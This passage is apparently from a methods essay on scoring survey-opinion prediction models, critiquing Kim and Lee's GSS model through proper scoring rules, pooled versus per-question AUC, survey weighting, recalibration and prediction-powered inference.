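| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
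| Estimated share who agree | 52% | 26% | 50% |
| Log-loss | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

On both log-loss and the Brier score, the halved predictions are worse than giving everyone 0.5, although they rank people much better.

Log-loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a person's true chance of agreeing is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected penalty is

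$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term, $q(1-q)$, comes from the person's unpredictability, and no model can reduce it. The first term is zero only when $p = q$. If somebody has a 70% chance of agreeing, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a prediction of 1 has one of 0.30. Using the absolute difference instead of its square would reverse this order, giving 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7 and 0.30 for a prediction of 1.

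The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a single answer can't exceed 1, but the log-loss penalty has no upper limit. If a model predicts a 99.9% chance that a person agrees, and that person disagrees, the Brier penalty is 0.998 and the log-loss penalty is 6.9. One such answer can noticeably worsen the average log-loss of a small sample, so the Brier score is steadier, but log-loss exposes overconfidence better.

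Both scores are harder to read than AUC because their scale depends on how evenly people are split. If 5% of people agree, giving everyone a probability of 0.05 produces a Brier score of about 0.05. This looks excellent next to the 0.19 in the example, even though the predictions don't distinguish between people. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) lists a scaled version that corrects for this by comparing the Brier score with that of a model that gives everyone the observed share. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than that model. The original predictions score 0.23 and the halved ones −0.06.

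A poor Brier score can result from a bad ranking or from bad probabilities, so it is most informative alongside AUC. Doubling the halved probabilities would correct them completely, but rescaling the scores cannot improve a poor ranking. However, researchers need some real answers to know how far off the probabilities are, and they have none for a question that hasn't been asked.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* applied log-loss and the Brier score to prompted models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a probability for each answer option, its most probable option was right for 58.9% of GSS answers. A simple lookup of how people with the same demographics usually answer was equally accurate. Accuracy didn't show that the model's probabilities were slightly worse, with a log-loss of 0.84 compared with 0.81 for the lookup. These losses mean that the model gave the real answer a probability of about 43%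 on average (the geometric mean), and the lookup gave it about 44%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the gap was wider, at 36% compared with 45% for the lookup.

Kim and Lee report AUC, accuracy and F1 for individual predictions, but not log-loss on the hidden answers or a Brier score. Leaving these out is common. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviewed papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy and AUC dominated, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log-loss. The gap is still significant here because Kim and Lee trained the model by minimizing log-loss, which encourages accurate probabilities on the training data but doesn't guarantee them for a hidden year or an unfamiliar question.

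### Kim and Lee's results by task

The scores for the three tasks, with accuracy and F1 at a cut-off of 0.5, are:

| Task | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Retrodiction | 0.862 | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| Unasked opinion prediction | 0.701 | 0.648 | 0.659 |

For imputation, the model scores a randomly chosen positive answer higher than a randomly chosen negative one about 87% of the time. Kim and Lee pool the answers to all questions, so the two answers in a pair usually belong to different questions. The model gets roughly 22% of individual answers wrong in imputation and retrodiction, and about 35% wrong when it has never seen an answer to the question.

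All three measures put the tasks in the same order, so the drop for unasked questions doesn't depend on the choice of score. Accuracy and F1 together suggest that about half of all answers are positive, so predicting "agree" every time would be right only about half the time, which is too low to explain the accuracy figures. However, many individual questions are lopsided, and guessing the most common answer to each one would do better.

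Kim and Lee's lower AUC for retrodiction, 0.829, comes with an accuracy of 0.739. The gap probably comes from questions with no other year to learn from, and the accuracy figures allow a rough check. The headline accuracy of 0.776 matches the average over the 12 million answers that do have another year. To bring the overall figure down to 0.739, the model would have to predict only 54% of the remaining answers correctly, well below its 65% for unasked questions in general. Questions that the GSS asked only once may be unusually hard to predict, or the two sets of results may differ in some other way.

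If the explanation is correct, 0.862 is the better guide to real retrodiction, which always starts from at least one year of answers. It is less comparable with the 0.868 for imputation, which covers all the questions, including those asked only once. The difference of 0.006 therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses when a whole year of answers is missing.

Results for unasked questions also vary between rounds of cross-validation. In an experiment on a single round, the same model had an AUC of 0.671 and an accuracy of 0.620, compared with 0.701 and 0.648 over all ten. Each round hides a different set of questions, and some sets are probably much easier to predict than others.

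## Why an AUC pooled over many questions can mislead

Kim and Lee compute their main AUCs by pooling answers to thousands of questions. A model can raise a pooled AUC by predicting which answers are popular or which people give them, so it can score well by predicting popularity alone.

Suppose 100 people answer two questions. Ninety agree with question one and ten agree with question two. A model that uses only these shares gives everyone a 0.9 probability of agreeing with question one and a 0.1 probability of agreeing with question two. Everyone has the same score within each question, so the AUC for each question is 0.5.

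Pooling produces 100 positive and 100 negative answers, which make 10,000 pairs. A correctly ordered pair counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Positive answer | Negative answer | Number of pairs | Scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question one | Question two | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 0.9 against 0.1 | 8,100 |
| Question one | Question one | 90 × 10 = 900 | 0.9 against 0.9 | 450 |
| Question two | Question two | 10 × 90 = 900 | 0.1 against 0.1 | 450 |
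| Question two | Question one | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0.1 against 0.9 | 0 |

The total credit is 9,000 out of 10,000, so the pooled AUC is 0.90.

A model with the opposite strengths gets a much lower pooled AUC than the model that can't distinguish between any two people. Suppose a model ranks the 100 people perfectly on each question, with every supporter above every opponent, but scores them from 1 to 100 on both questions, even though one is more popular. Its AUC on each question is 1. But supporters of question one have scores from 11 to 100 and opponents of question two have scores from 1 to 90, so it gets only 4,900 of the 8,100 points for those pairs. Its pooled AUC is 0.68.

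Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the general formula. They had uses such as credit scoring in mind, where a good overall AUC can hide poor rankings within one group of applicants, but the groups can equally be survey questions:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\text{AUC}_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{P_i N_j}{P N}$$

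Here $P_i$ is the number of positive answers to question $i$, $N_j$ is the number of negative answers to question $j$, and $P$ and $N$ are the totals. $\text{AUC}_{ij}$ compares the positive answers to question $i$ with the negative answers to question $j$. Only the terms with $i = j$ are per-question AUCs, and in the example they have a combined weight of 0.18.

With thousands of questions pooled, fewer than 1% of the pairs in Kim and Lee's AUC compare two answers to the same question. The GSS data contains about 14.5 million answers, and no question has more than 68,846, one for each respondent. Knowing about people still helps with the other pairs because it moves each prediction closer to the real answer, but knowing which answers are popular helps in the same way.

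How much popularity alone can earn depends on the questionnaire. If every question has the same number of answers, a model that knows only the shares has a pooled AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{4\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average share who agree and $D$ is the average gap between the shares of two questions drawn at random, counting draws of the same question twice. When $\bar{s}$ is one half, this is just 0.5 plus the average gap. If the shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average gap would be a third and the AUC 0.83. If every question split people 50 to 50, it would be 0.5. Adding lopsided questions to a test can therefore raise the pooled AUC without any improvement in the model.

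### Shuffling the respondents

Kim and Lee ran an experiment that gives some idea of how much popularity contributes to their scores. They randomly shuffled one of the trained retrodiction model's three sets of vectors and left the other two in place.

| Vectors shuffled | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.766 |
| Years | 0.849 | 0.761 |
| Respondents | 0.720 | 0.660 |
| Questions | 0.509 | 0.508 |

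Shuffling the respondent vectors makes the model predict Ana's answer from someone else's vector. This removes the information about Ana but keeps the question and the year. The AUC still reaches 0.720, about three fifths of the way from chance to the original score.

The 0.720 is a rough estimate of the AUC that popularity alone would give, and it is probably too low. In the two-question example, suppose a perfect model gives every supporter a 1 and every opponent a 0. After shuffling, question one still has 90 ones and 10 zeros, but they are randomly assigned to people. The pooled AUC is then 0.82, compared with 0.90 if everyone is given the question's share. The shuffled AUC is lower because the random variation between people puts some pairs from different questions in the wrong order.

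Shuffling may also create combinations that were absent from the model's training data, such as a 1974 respondent in the 2018 survey. Because each respondent took part in only one year, a respondent's vector can also encode some of what was particular to that year. Shuffling the respondents would then remove information about the year too, which might explain why shuffling the year vectors themselves lowers the AUC so little. A more direct test would be to use the question's average share in the training years as the prediction for every respondent and compute the pooled AUC.

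The fall to 0.509 with shuffled question vectors doesn't isolate the effect of popularity either. Without the right question, the model can't make use of the respondent's vector, because a liberal vector points towards "agree" on some questions and "disagree" on others. Shuffling the questions therefore stops the model from using either the popularity of answers or the differences between respondents. This is why the separate drops, 0.137 for respondents and 0.348 for questions, add up to more than the 0.357 by which the original AUC exceeded chance.

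Kim and Lee call performance on unasked questions modest, but they also describe the AUC of 0.701 as comparable to or better than recent language models on other social science tasks without fine-tuning. However, it is lower than the 0.720 that the retrodiction model gets with the wrong people's vectors. The accuracy for unasked questions, 0.648, is also lower than the retrodiction model's 0.660 with shuffled vectors.

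The model may still have some ability to predict who would agree with a new question. Unlike in retrodiction, it has to infer an answer's popularity from the wording, and its predicted shares correlate with the observed ones at only 0.68. Errors in these shares may lower the pooled AUC, while an ability to distinguish between respondents may raise it. A pooled AUC of 0.701 is compatible with many combinations of the two, including one in which the model can barely tell respondents apart. Shuffling the respondents in the unasked task would help to separate the two effects, but Kim and Lee report that experiment only for retrodiction.

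The same ambiguity affects comparisons between language models. Alpaca's advantage over RoBERTa-large on unasked questions might come from better predictions of which answers are popular, of who gives them, or both.

### How much AUC varies between questions

Kim and Lee publish separate retrodiction AUCs for 80 questions: the 40 whose answers correlate most strongly with political ideology and the 40 whose answers correlate least. These are some from the first group:

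| Question | AUC |
|---|---|
| Abortion if the family can't afford more children | 0.941 |
| Abortion if the woman is not married | 0.931 |
| Abortion for any reason | 0.907 |
| Same-sex couples have the right to marry | 0.851 |
| "I consider myself pro-choice" | 0.797 |
| Police treat white people better than Black people | 0.713 |
| Trust in the news media | 0.523 |
| Own position from left to right in politics | 0.510 |
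| Approval of the president's job performance | 0.443 |
| "I consider myself pro-life" | 0.388 |

Only 9 of the 80 questions have an AUC above the pooled figure of 0.862, and only 16 exceed the lower pooled figure of 0.829. The median AUC is 0.79 among the questions most closely related to ideology and 0.66 among the least related. The 80 questions are not a random sample of the 3,699, so these medians may not be typical, but they show how little we can infer about any one question from the pooled figure. The pooled AUC of 0.862 would badly mislead a researcher who wanted to know how well the model separates people who trust the news media from people who don't.

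Questions on the same subject can have very different AUCs. Six abortion questions have AUCs above 0.9, while the statement about being pro-life has the lowest of the 80. Kim and Lee don't explain the contrast. A strong link with ideology doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. Across all questions, the strength of that link has a rank correlation of only 0.225 with AUC. The model does well on some questions that have little to do with ideology, including how often people pray in private and whether a socialist should be allowed to teach. Kim and Lee suggest that answers to ideological questions with low AUCs, such as those on wealth inequality and the news media, depend on dispositions that the rest of the GSS captures poorly.

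The published results give one AUC per question but don't specify whether it pools the years or averages over them. Pooling years can distort a per-question AUC just as pooling questions distorts the overall one. Suppose 40 of 100 people agree in 2016 and 60 of 100 in 2018, and a model retrodicts each year from the other, giving everyone a score of 0.6 in 2016 and 0.4 in 2018. The AUC is 0.5 within each year but 0.40 pooled over both, because the year with more supporters has the lower scores. When opinion follows a steady trend and the model tracks it, pooling inflates the AUC instead. The published results don't show whether either effect matters for a particular question.

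### Scoring each respondent separately

Grouping the answers by person instead of by question doesn't solve the problem. A per-respondent AUC measures whether the model gives higher scores to the statements a person agrees with than to the ones they don't. Knowing which statements are popular helps the model here too, because most people agree with most of the popular statements.

In the two-question example, suppose the ten people who agree with question two also agree with question one. Eighty people then agree only with question one, and the model that uses only the shares ranks their two answers correctly. The other 20 gave the same answer to both questions, so their AUC is undefined. The average per-respondent AUC is therefore 1, even though the model makes the same predictions for everyone.

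The same choice explains a large disagreement about "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person using information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 new outcomes. They calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers across people, separately for each outcome, and it averaged only 0.20. An earlier study by Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person.

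*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed Peng and colleagues' data and calculated, for each of 1,567 participants, the correlation between predicted and actual answers across questions. The correlation averaged 0.350 for GPT-4.1, which was given the full record of the participant's earlier answers. It averaged 0.415 when the prediction for each question was the mean of other people's answers, which uses no information about the participant.

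Per-respondent scores also depend on which questions a person received. Someone who mostly answered lopsided questions tends to have a higher AUC than someone who mostly answered divisive ones, even if the model captures both people's views equally well. When Kim and Lee compare AUCs between social groups, they therefore control for how lopsided the questions were in each respondent's year and how many of them the person answered.

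### Why lopsided questions have higher AUCs

Lopsided questions raise pooled and per-respondent AUCs because their shares are far apart, so ranking by popularity alone puts more pairs in the right order. If 70% of respondents agree with one question and 30% with another, a model that uses only these shares has a pooled AUC of 0.70. With shares of 90% and 10%, the AUC is 0.90.

Knowing each question's population share can't explain why Kim and Lee also found higher AUC within lopsided questions, because within a single question that knowledge alone gives an AUC of only 0.5. They suggest, without testing it, that very popular and very unpopular opinions may have more distinctive patterns.

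AUC may also be higher for rare opinions for a statistical reason. If agreement depends on a trait that varies smoothly across the population, people who hold a rare opinion tend to come from one end of the scale, where they are easy to separate from everyone else. On an evenly split question, many supporters and opponents are close together in the middle. Suppose the trait is normally distributed and each standard deviation multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.4. Ranking people by the trait then gives an AUC of 0.86 when half the population agrees and close to 0.92 when hardly anyone does. The trait has the same effect on the odds in both cases, so even a per-question AUC is safer for comparing two models on one question than for comparing two questions.

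### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark that tests whether a model can tell people apart should compute AUC separately for each question in each year, then report the median, the spread and the proportion of questions below 0.5. Kim and Lee already compute AUCs by question and year for some of their regressions, so this would take little extra work. The pooled AUC could remain as a secondary figure, reported alongside the pooled AUC of a model that assigns every respondent the question's population share.

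A benchmark that averages per-question AUCs should state its choices, such as how it weights the questions and how it handles those with no AUC. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) describes the same problem with pooled AUC in recommender systems, which predict what users will click on or buy. A model could have a better pooled AUC in tests but perform worse in use. The paper instead averages the AUCs of separate groups, each made up of one user's responses to ads in one position, and gives more weight to groups with more views or clicks. It drops groups in which all the responses are the same, since they have no AUC.

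Weighting each question's AUC by its number of answers would favour questions that the GSS has asked for decades, while equal weights would let a noisy AUC based on ten supporters count as much as a precise one. The name "AUC" is also ambiguous, since *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that some software libraries use it for the pooled version and others for the average over users.

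Log-loss and the Brier score are easier to break down by question than a pooled AUC, because the overall score is the average of the question scores, weighted by the number of answers. But predicting each question's share accurately also improves these scores, so they still need to be compared with the share-only model's scores.

For answers on longer scales, Peng and colleagues show why a benchmark should report the correlation across people for each question. Giving the twins all the personal data instead of none raised their average accuracy only from 0.734 to 0.748, while the average correlation rose from 0.080 to 0.197. That correlation is still weak, but it reflects the added information much more clearly.

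Ahn and colleagues propose a single measure, de-meaned R², that removes popularity before pooling. They subtract each question's average human answer from both the predictions and the real answers, then take the squared correlation of what remains. In Peng and colleagues' data, the best set of predictions scored 4.44%. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants, the score never rose above 0.036% in 10,000 attempts. A measure of knowledge about individuals should fall to nearly zero when the individuals are mixed up, but Kim and Lee's pooled AUC stayed at 0.720. De-meaned R² can still reach 100% when every predicted deviation is half its true size, so a benchmark also has to check the size of the predictions, especially if a researcher plans to add them up into a population share.

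## From individual predictions to a population share

To estimate what share of the population agrees with a statement, Kim and Lee take the predicted probabilities for everyone interviewed in a given year and average them using the survey weights. If respondent $i$ has weight $w_i$ and a predicted probability of agreeing $p_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Replacing each $p_i$ with the person's real answer, 0 or 1, gives the observed share. The same formula can be used for retrodiction, because everyone the GSS interviewed in 1990 has a weight, whether or not the question was included that year.

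### Where the weights come from

Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) is a typical account of how pollsters build weights. The survey firm SSRS drew 19,860 addresses from the US Postal Service's list, and 5,511 adults answered online, on paper or by phone.

The weights first correct for unequal chances of selection. SSRS drew more addresses from some neighbourhoods than their share of the country's addresses. Areas where at least 75% of people are Hispanic and at least 65% have no more than a high school education contain 1.4% of the country's addresses but made up 9.5% of the sample. A household there was about nine times as likely to be selected as one in the largest category, which covers most of the country. The base weight corrects for this by counting people less if their address was more likely to be selected. It also adjusts for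 household size, because only one adult per household answers. An adult who lives with two other adults is a third as likely to be selected as one who lives alone, and so counts three times as much.

Only 30% of the eligible households responded, and some kinds of people respond more readily than others. Pew Research Center therefore adjusts the base weights until the weighted sample matches population totals for age, gender, education, race, region and other characteristics. Most of these totals come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The procedure, called raking, matches one set of totals at a time. Matching education can disturb the match on age, so Pew repeats the cycle until all the totals fit. For the 2026 survey, Pew also matches turnout and the candidates' vote shares in the 2024 presidential election.

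Raking removes nonresponse error only if the people who answered hold the same views as people with the same characteristics who didn't. For example, a raked sample can contain the right share of young graduates but still have too many who trust pollsters.

Uneven weights also make estimates less precise, because a few people with large weights can move the result. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, approximately 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). It was about 1.8 here, so the 5,511 interviews are as precise as a simple random sample of 2,994. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had counted equally. To limit the loss, Pew Research Center trims the largest and smallest 1% of weights.

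### How weights can magnify a model's error

Weights correct the make-up of the sample but don't change the predictions. Suppose a sample has 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, while the population is 60% A and 40% B. Each person in A gets a weight of 0.75 (60/80) and each person in B a weight of 2 (40/20). In this example, the model is right about group A but overestimates agreement in group B.

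| | Group A | Group B | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | 70% | 30% | 62% | 54% |
| Predicted agreement | 70% | 50% | 66% | 62% |
| Error, in points | 0 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Weighting doubles the model's error, from 4 points to 8, because group B now makes up two fifths of the total instead of one fifth. The weighted prediction is still the better estimate of the population, because the unweighted prediction of 66% is 12 points above the true share of 54%, with 8 points due to the make-up of the sample and 4 to the model. A researcher should therefore keep the weights and try to improve the predictions for group B.

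In general, the error in the weighted share is

$$\sum_g W_g\,(\hat{p}_g - p_g)$$

where $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, and $\hat{p}_g$ and $p_g$ are its predicted and real agreement. Errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model had also put group A at 60%, which is 10 points too low, the total error would have been only 2 points, even though the predictions for both groups were wrong.

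Kim and Lee acknowledge that weights can magnify errors. They give the example of Black respondents, who have larger weights than White respondents and less accurate predictions. But less accurate individual predictions don't necessarily make the population share less accurate. That happens when the errors within a group tend to be in the same direction, which AUC doesn't measure.

Independent errors about individuals mostly cancel. In a sample of 1,000 people with equal weights, they typically move the share by no more than about 1.6 points. An error about the question itself is a further problem because it shifts all the predictions together. Kim and Lee predicted answers to both versions of the marriage question for the same 68,846 respondents, changing only the question's vector. Average predicted agreement was 37.4% for the statement that same-sex couples "have the right" to marry and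 27.9% for the statement that they "should have the right". Part of this gap may be a real effect of the wording. But if a small change in one vector can move the average by more than nine points, a slightly wrong vector could produce a large error that neither weighting nor a bigger sample would remove.

### Averaging probabilities and counting predictions

A researcher could also turn each probability into a prediction of "agree" or "disagree" and count the people predicted to agree. This usually gives a different share. In the following example, the probabilities are exactly right and everyone has the same weight.

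| People | Probability of agreeing | Expected to agree | Counted with a cut-off of 0.5 | Counted with a cut-off of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 24 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all 100 | | 64% | 80% | 40% |

Averaging the probabilities gives the correct share, 64%. The cut-off of 0.5 gives the most accurate individual predictions possible, with 76% expected to be right, but it overestimates the share by 16 points because it wrongly predicts agreement for 20 people and disagreement for only 4. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a study of how to estimate the frequency of a category from a classifier's output, describes the cause. Counting treats everyone on the same side of the cut-off as equally likely to be a positive case, so a probability of 0.6 counts the same as one of 0.9.

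Counting can still work well if real answers are available for choosing the cut-off. *SignalCount* (2026) tests counting and averaging on a different problem, estimating how many records in a database meet a condition. With a cut-off of 0.35, chosen using other data, counting had a median error of 21.6% of the true number and did better than averaging. But the error rose to 157.5% with a cut-off of 0.1 and 88.3% with a cut-off of 0.9. If nobody has answered a question yet, a researcher can't know which cut-off will work well for it.

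Another option is to correct the count using the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{adjusted share} = \frac{\text{counted share} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 correctly identifies 60 of the 64 supporters but also counts 20 of the 36 opponents as supporters. This gives a share of 80%, which the formula corrects to 64%. Estimating these rates also requires real answers, and rates from one question may not hold for another. In *SignalCount*, the correction was unreliable for rare cases, and it estimated zero every time the true rate was below 1%.

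### Kim and Lee's recalibration step

Kim and Lee average probabilities, but they don't use the weighted average as their final estimate. They pass it through a logistic curve with two fitted coefficients:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{adjusted}} = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \hat{P}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is also the last step of the model, where it turns each person's raw score into a probability. Kim and Lee added the adjustment because they found that the plain average could be too high or too low, especially when the true share was close to 0% or 100%. They attribute these errors to Jensen's inequality, which implies that applying a curved function to an average generally gives a different result from averaging the function's values ($\sigma(\mathbb{E}[X]) \neq \mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)]$).

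Jensen's inequality doesn't explain the bias, because Kim and Lee average probabilities, not raw scores. Suppose two people have raw scores of 0 and 4. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. Averaging the raw scores first gives 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. Jensen's inequality concerns the gap between 0.74 and 0.88, which would be a problem for a researcher who averaged the raw scores first. Averaging the probabilities is the right way to estimate the share. If both probabilities are correct, the expected number of people who agree is 0.50 + 0.98 = 1.48 out of two, or 74%.

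The same holds for any number of people. Predictions are calibrated if, among people given a probability $p$, a proportion $p$ really agree. Writing $Y$ for the real answer and averaging over the weighted population,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid p]\big] = \mathbb{E}[p]$$

The left side is the true share and the right side is the average predicted probability. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the function that produced the probabilities. If the averages are consistently too high or too low, the probabilities are miscalibrated, and the extra step can correct that.

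The model has to be calibrated in the weighted population, not only in the sample. In the example with groups A and B, a model that gave everyone a probability of 0.62 would be calibrated in the sample, where 62% agree. Its weighted average would also be 62%, 8 points above the population share. Kim and Lee don't mention survey weights when they describe how they trained their model, so the training probably encourages calibration only in the sample.

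Errors near 0% and 100% don't always indicate miscalibration. Suppose 5% of people agree on one question and 15% on another, and the model has no information to distinguish them. Predicting 10% for both is calibrated across the pair, but too high for the first question. A researcher who sorted the results by true share would see overprediction near 0%. The recalibration curve couldn't remove it, because it would change both 10% predictions to the same number.

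The formula, at least as Kim and Lee write it, also distorts some correct shares whatever the coefficients. If shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, coefficients of about −2.5 and 5 come closest to leaving correct shares unchanged, but they turn a correct 2% into 8% and a correct 30% into 27%. The distortion is largest at the extremes, where the step is supposed to help most. The usual remedy is to replace $\hat{P}$ inside the sigmoid with its log-odds, $\ln(\hat{P}/(1-\hat{P}))$, so that coefficients of 0 and 1 leave every share unchanged.

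The original formula would make more sense if the aggregate were an average of raw scores. Jensen's inequality would then be relevant too, but Kim and Lee say they aggregate probabilities. The step may still reduce the overall error, because a steep curve can spread out predictions that are too close to the middle. Kim and Lee don't report results without the step, so its contribution is unknown.

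They also don't say which data they used to fit the two coefficients, or whether all questions share one pair. This affects how much their population-level results prove. If the coefficients come from answers left in the training data, anyone using the method could fit them the same way. If they come from the hidden answers, those answers helped produce the predictions they were supposed to test.

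How much that would matter depends on the number of coefficients. One pair fitted to all 8,858 combinations of question and year in the retrodiction test could remove a general tendency to predict too high or too low, but could do little to improve individual predictions. A separate pair for each question could be far more misleading, because two coefficients could usually reproduce both observed shares exactly for a question with two hidden years. A single rising curve for all questions would leave the ranking of the predicted shares unchanged, so this uncertainty affects the reported average errors more than the rank correlations.

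A clean test would fit the coefficients to hidden answers from other rounds of cross-validation. Answers the model trained on are less suitable because its predictions for them tend to be too accurate to show how it errs on hidden answers.

### Correcting the share with real answers

A researcher who can put the question to even a few hundred people has a more reliable way to correct the predicted share. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine predictions for a large group with real answers from a small one. For a mean, such as the share who agree, their estimate is

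$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{f}_{\text{large}} + \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{small}} - \bar{f}_{\text{small}}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction for a person, based on what the researcher knows about them, $Y$ is a real answer, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the average prediction for the $N$ people in the large group. The term in brackets measures how far off the predictions were, on average, for the $n$ people who gave real answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

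Suppose the model from the example with groups A and B predicts that 62% of the million adults described in a file agree. A pollster asks 500 randomly chosen adults, and 53% agree. The model's average prediction for the same 500 people is 61%. The correction is 53 − 61 = −8 points, so the estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

The estimate is right on average however biased the model is, since $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y - f] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$. But the 500 real answers would also be right on average without a model. The predictions are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. The variances of the two estimates are

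$$\text{real answers only: } \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n} \qquad\quad \text{with predictions: } \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

When $N$ is very large, the predictions make the estimate more precise if the errors $Y - f$ vary less than the answers $Y$. In the example, the real answers remove the model's 8-point bias, and the variance falls from 0.248 to 0.220, which reduces the margin of error from 4.4 points to 4.1. Interviewing another 65 people would have reduced it by about the same amount.

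Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured these savings for 37 outcomes, mostly opinions, in the 2022 GSS. Their large group was the roughly 3.4 million people in the American Community Survey. Since that survey doesn't ask for opinions, the predictions could use only characteristics recorded in both surveys, such as age, race, education, occupation and income. Wei and Zhu used weighted averages throughout the formula to allow for unequal chances of selection.

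Using a conventional model trained on earlier GSS waves was equivalent to adding 7.5% more respondents on average, compared with 2.8% for the best prompted language model. For a survey of 3,544 people, that is about 266 and 99 extra interviews. The gains varied a lot between questions, reaching 21 to 23% for marijuana legalization, home ownership, computer use and social class.

The gains are small because demographics explain little of the variation in most opinions. If a model explains a proportion $R^2$ of the variance in the answers and its predictions are on the right scale, $n$ interviews combined with the model give about the same precision as $n/(1-R^2)$ interviews without it. An $R^2$ of 0.1 is equivalent to 11% more interviews, and 0.4 to 67% more. Kim and Lee's model might do better because it also uses people's other answers, but a census file doesn't contain those.

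It could be more useful within a single survey. Kim and Lee suggest giving each of 1,000 participants ten questions out of twenty and predicting their answers to the other ten. If the survey assigned the questions at random, the answers from people who were asked a question could supply the correction for those who weren't. The predictions for people who answered would have to come from versions of the model trained without those answers. Otherwise the model would appear more accurate than it is, and the correction would be too small. The savings would be smaller than with a census file, because $N$ would be about 500 instead of several million.

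Language models have an advantage on new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. Wei and Zhu used GPT-5-mini to predict how people rated their own health, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model needed roughly 1,000 training answers to match it.

Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than using the real answers alone. For example, a model might predict only "agree" or "disagree" on a question that divides people evenly, and be right 65% of the time, about as often as Kim and Lee's model on unasked questions. If its mistakes are balanced, $Y - f$ is 0 for 65% of people and 1 or −1 for the rest, so its variance is 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the answers themselves. Adding the predictions would make an estimate from 500 interviews only as precise as one from about 357 interviews without them.

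*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem with a factor $\lambda$ that controls how much the predictions count:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_{\text{small}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{large}} - \bar{f}_{\text{small}}\big)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The method chooses $\lambda$ from the data. In the example, the best value is 0.3, which makes the 500 interviews as informative as about 549 interviews without predictions. With $\lambda$ at 1, they are only as informative as about 357, so giving the predictions full weight is worse than ignoring them.

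*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how many real answers a question needs. If a model overestimates everyone's probability of agreeing by 20 points, its predicted share is also 20 points too high and can't be used on its own. But subtracting 20 points from every prediction corrects the share completely, and the variance of $Y - f$ is the same as for an unbiased model. The number of real answers needed depends on this variance, which a researcher doesn't know for a new question until some people have answered it.

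The correction also requires the small sample and the large file to represent the same population after weighting. If supporters were more willing than opponents to take part, the corrected share would be too high, as in an ordinary poll. Wei and Zhu add that very small samples can make the correction unstable, which limits its use for small subgroups.

The main obstacle to retrodiction is that nobody can now interview a random sample of the public of 1990. A researcher could measure the model's error in a later year and subtract it from the 1990 estimate, but this works only if the error was the same in both years. That assumption is hard to justify for an issue like same-sex marriage, on which opinion changed a great deal in between.

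## Comparing predicted shares with observed shares

A test of predicted population shares compares two lists of percentages, one from the model and one from the survey. Kim and Lee's retrodiction test has 8,858 pairs of percentages, each for one question in one year. Researchers use several measures of how closely the lists agree, and the same predictions can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

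The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap. If $y_i$ is the observed share in pair $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted share and there are $N$ pairs,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

The percentage within a margin is the proportion of pairs with a gap of at most 3 points, or at most 5.

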